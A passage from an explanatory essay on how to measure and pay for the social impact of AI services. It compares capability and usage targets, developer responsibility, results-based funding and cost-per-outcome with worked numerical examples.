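Firm A can advertise a higher pass rate because most of its weak students dropped out. Counting everyone who enrolled reverses the ranking. Firm A might then refuse to enrol weak students, so a regulator would also need to know how able the students were at the start.

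Despite these problems, capability targets are still better than usage targets. A company can raise hours of use by making a tutor slower or more flattering, but to get more students through an unseen practical exam it usually has to teach them something. Examiners can make cheating harder by changing the faults each term. The Center for Global Development also advises using independent evaluators and established tests or official records. A company could still neglect skills that the exam leaves out, which is a reason to keep more than one measure even after capabilities become the main target.

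### How far a developer should answer for the result

An AI company may object that it doesn't build roads, run schools or write laws. Business Fights Poverty's *Staying Ambitious Harnessing AI for Social Impact* (2026) partly supports this objection. It concludes that AI's impact depends less on the model than on the system around it, including electricity and regulation. In London and Heidari's model of capability, a company mostly changes the resources available to a person, while other people and institutions determine much of the rest.

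A randomised trial partly addresses the protest. If farmers with and without an AI service use the same bad road, the difference between them can't be due to the road alone. But the road still affects how much the service helps. Advice might raise a farmer's income by $40 a year if she can get her vegetables to market, but by only $5 if she can't. It would be unfair to blame the company for the $35 difference unless it had promised farmers without market access the same gain.

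A company should still answer for conditions it could reasonably change. These can include conditions set by other companies, such as data charges, which Digital Green found a phone company willing to waive. An AI company cannot abolish the Saudi sponsorship system that tied the worker in *HearsayBench* to her employer, but it can work to stop its chatbot from giving her a wrong number for her embassy. UNDP says that AI's effects depend on "the decisions we make", but "we" includes companies, ministries and users, who each control different decisions.

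Paying companies by results could also drive them away from the people who most need help. If a funder paid $1 for every dollar that farmers gained, the company would earn $40 for each farmer near the road and $5 for each remote farmer, so it would have little reason to serve the remote district. Paying $8 per dollar gained in that district would earn the company $40 a farmer there too. The funder would then have to decide whether the money would do more good if a government spent it on the road.

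### Choosing measures for a purpose

A company can use model tests and usage logs for its weekly decisions, and test what people can do with a major new version before releasing it. It can't test every use of a general-purpose chatbot, but it could choose a few common uses with serious consequences, such as help with official letters, and follow a random sample of people who try them.

Funders also need to compare costs. Suppose a literacy app costs $50,000 for 50,000 users and enables 500 adults to read a letter who otherwise could not. A smaller programme costs $20,000 for 5,000 users and enables 400. The app costs less per user ($1 compared with $4) but more per additional reader ($100 compared with $50). If both serve similar adults and their new readers read equally well, the smaller programme is better value, although extra funding might not produce more readers at the same cost.

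A regulator can require companies to report results for everyone offered a service, with separate figures for groups at particular risk. Complaints or other signs of harm may justify acting before an impact study is complete.

Most citizens won't read hundreds of tables, but they could compare the number of people who use the housing office's chatbot with the share who complete a housing application without help. If chatbot use rose while that share fell, they would have good reason to ask the office for the detailed results.
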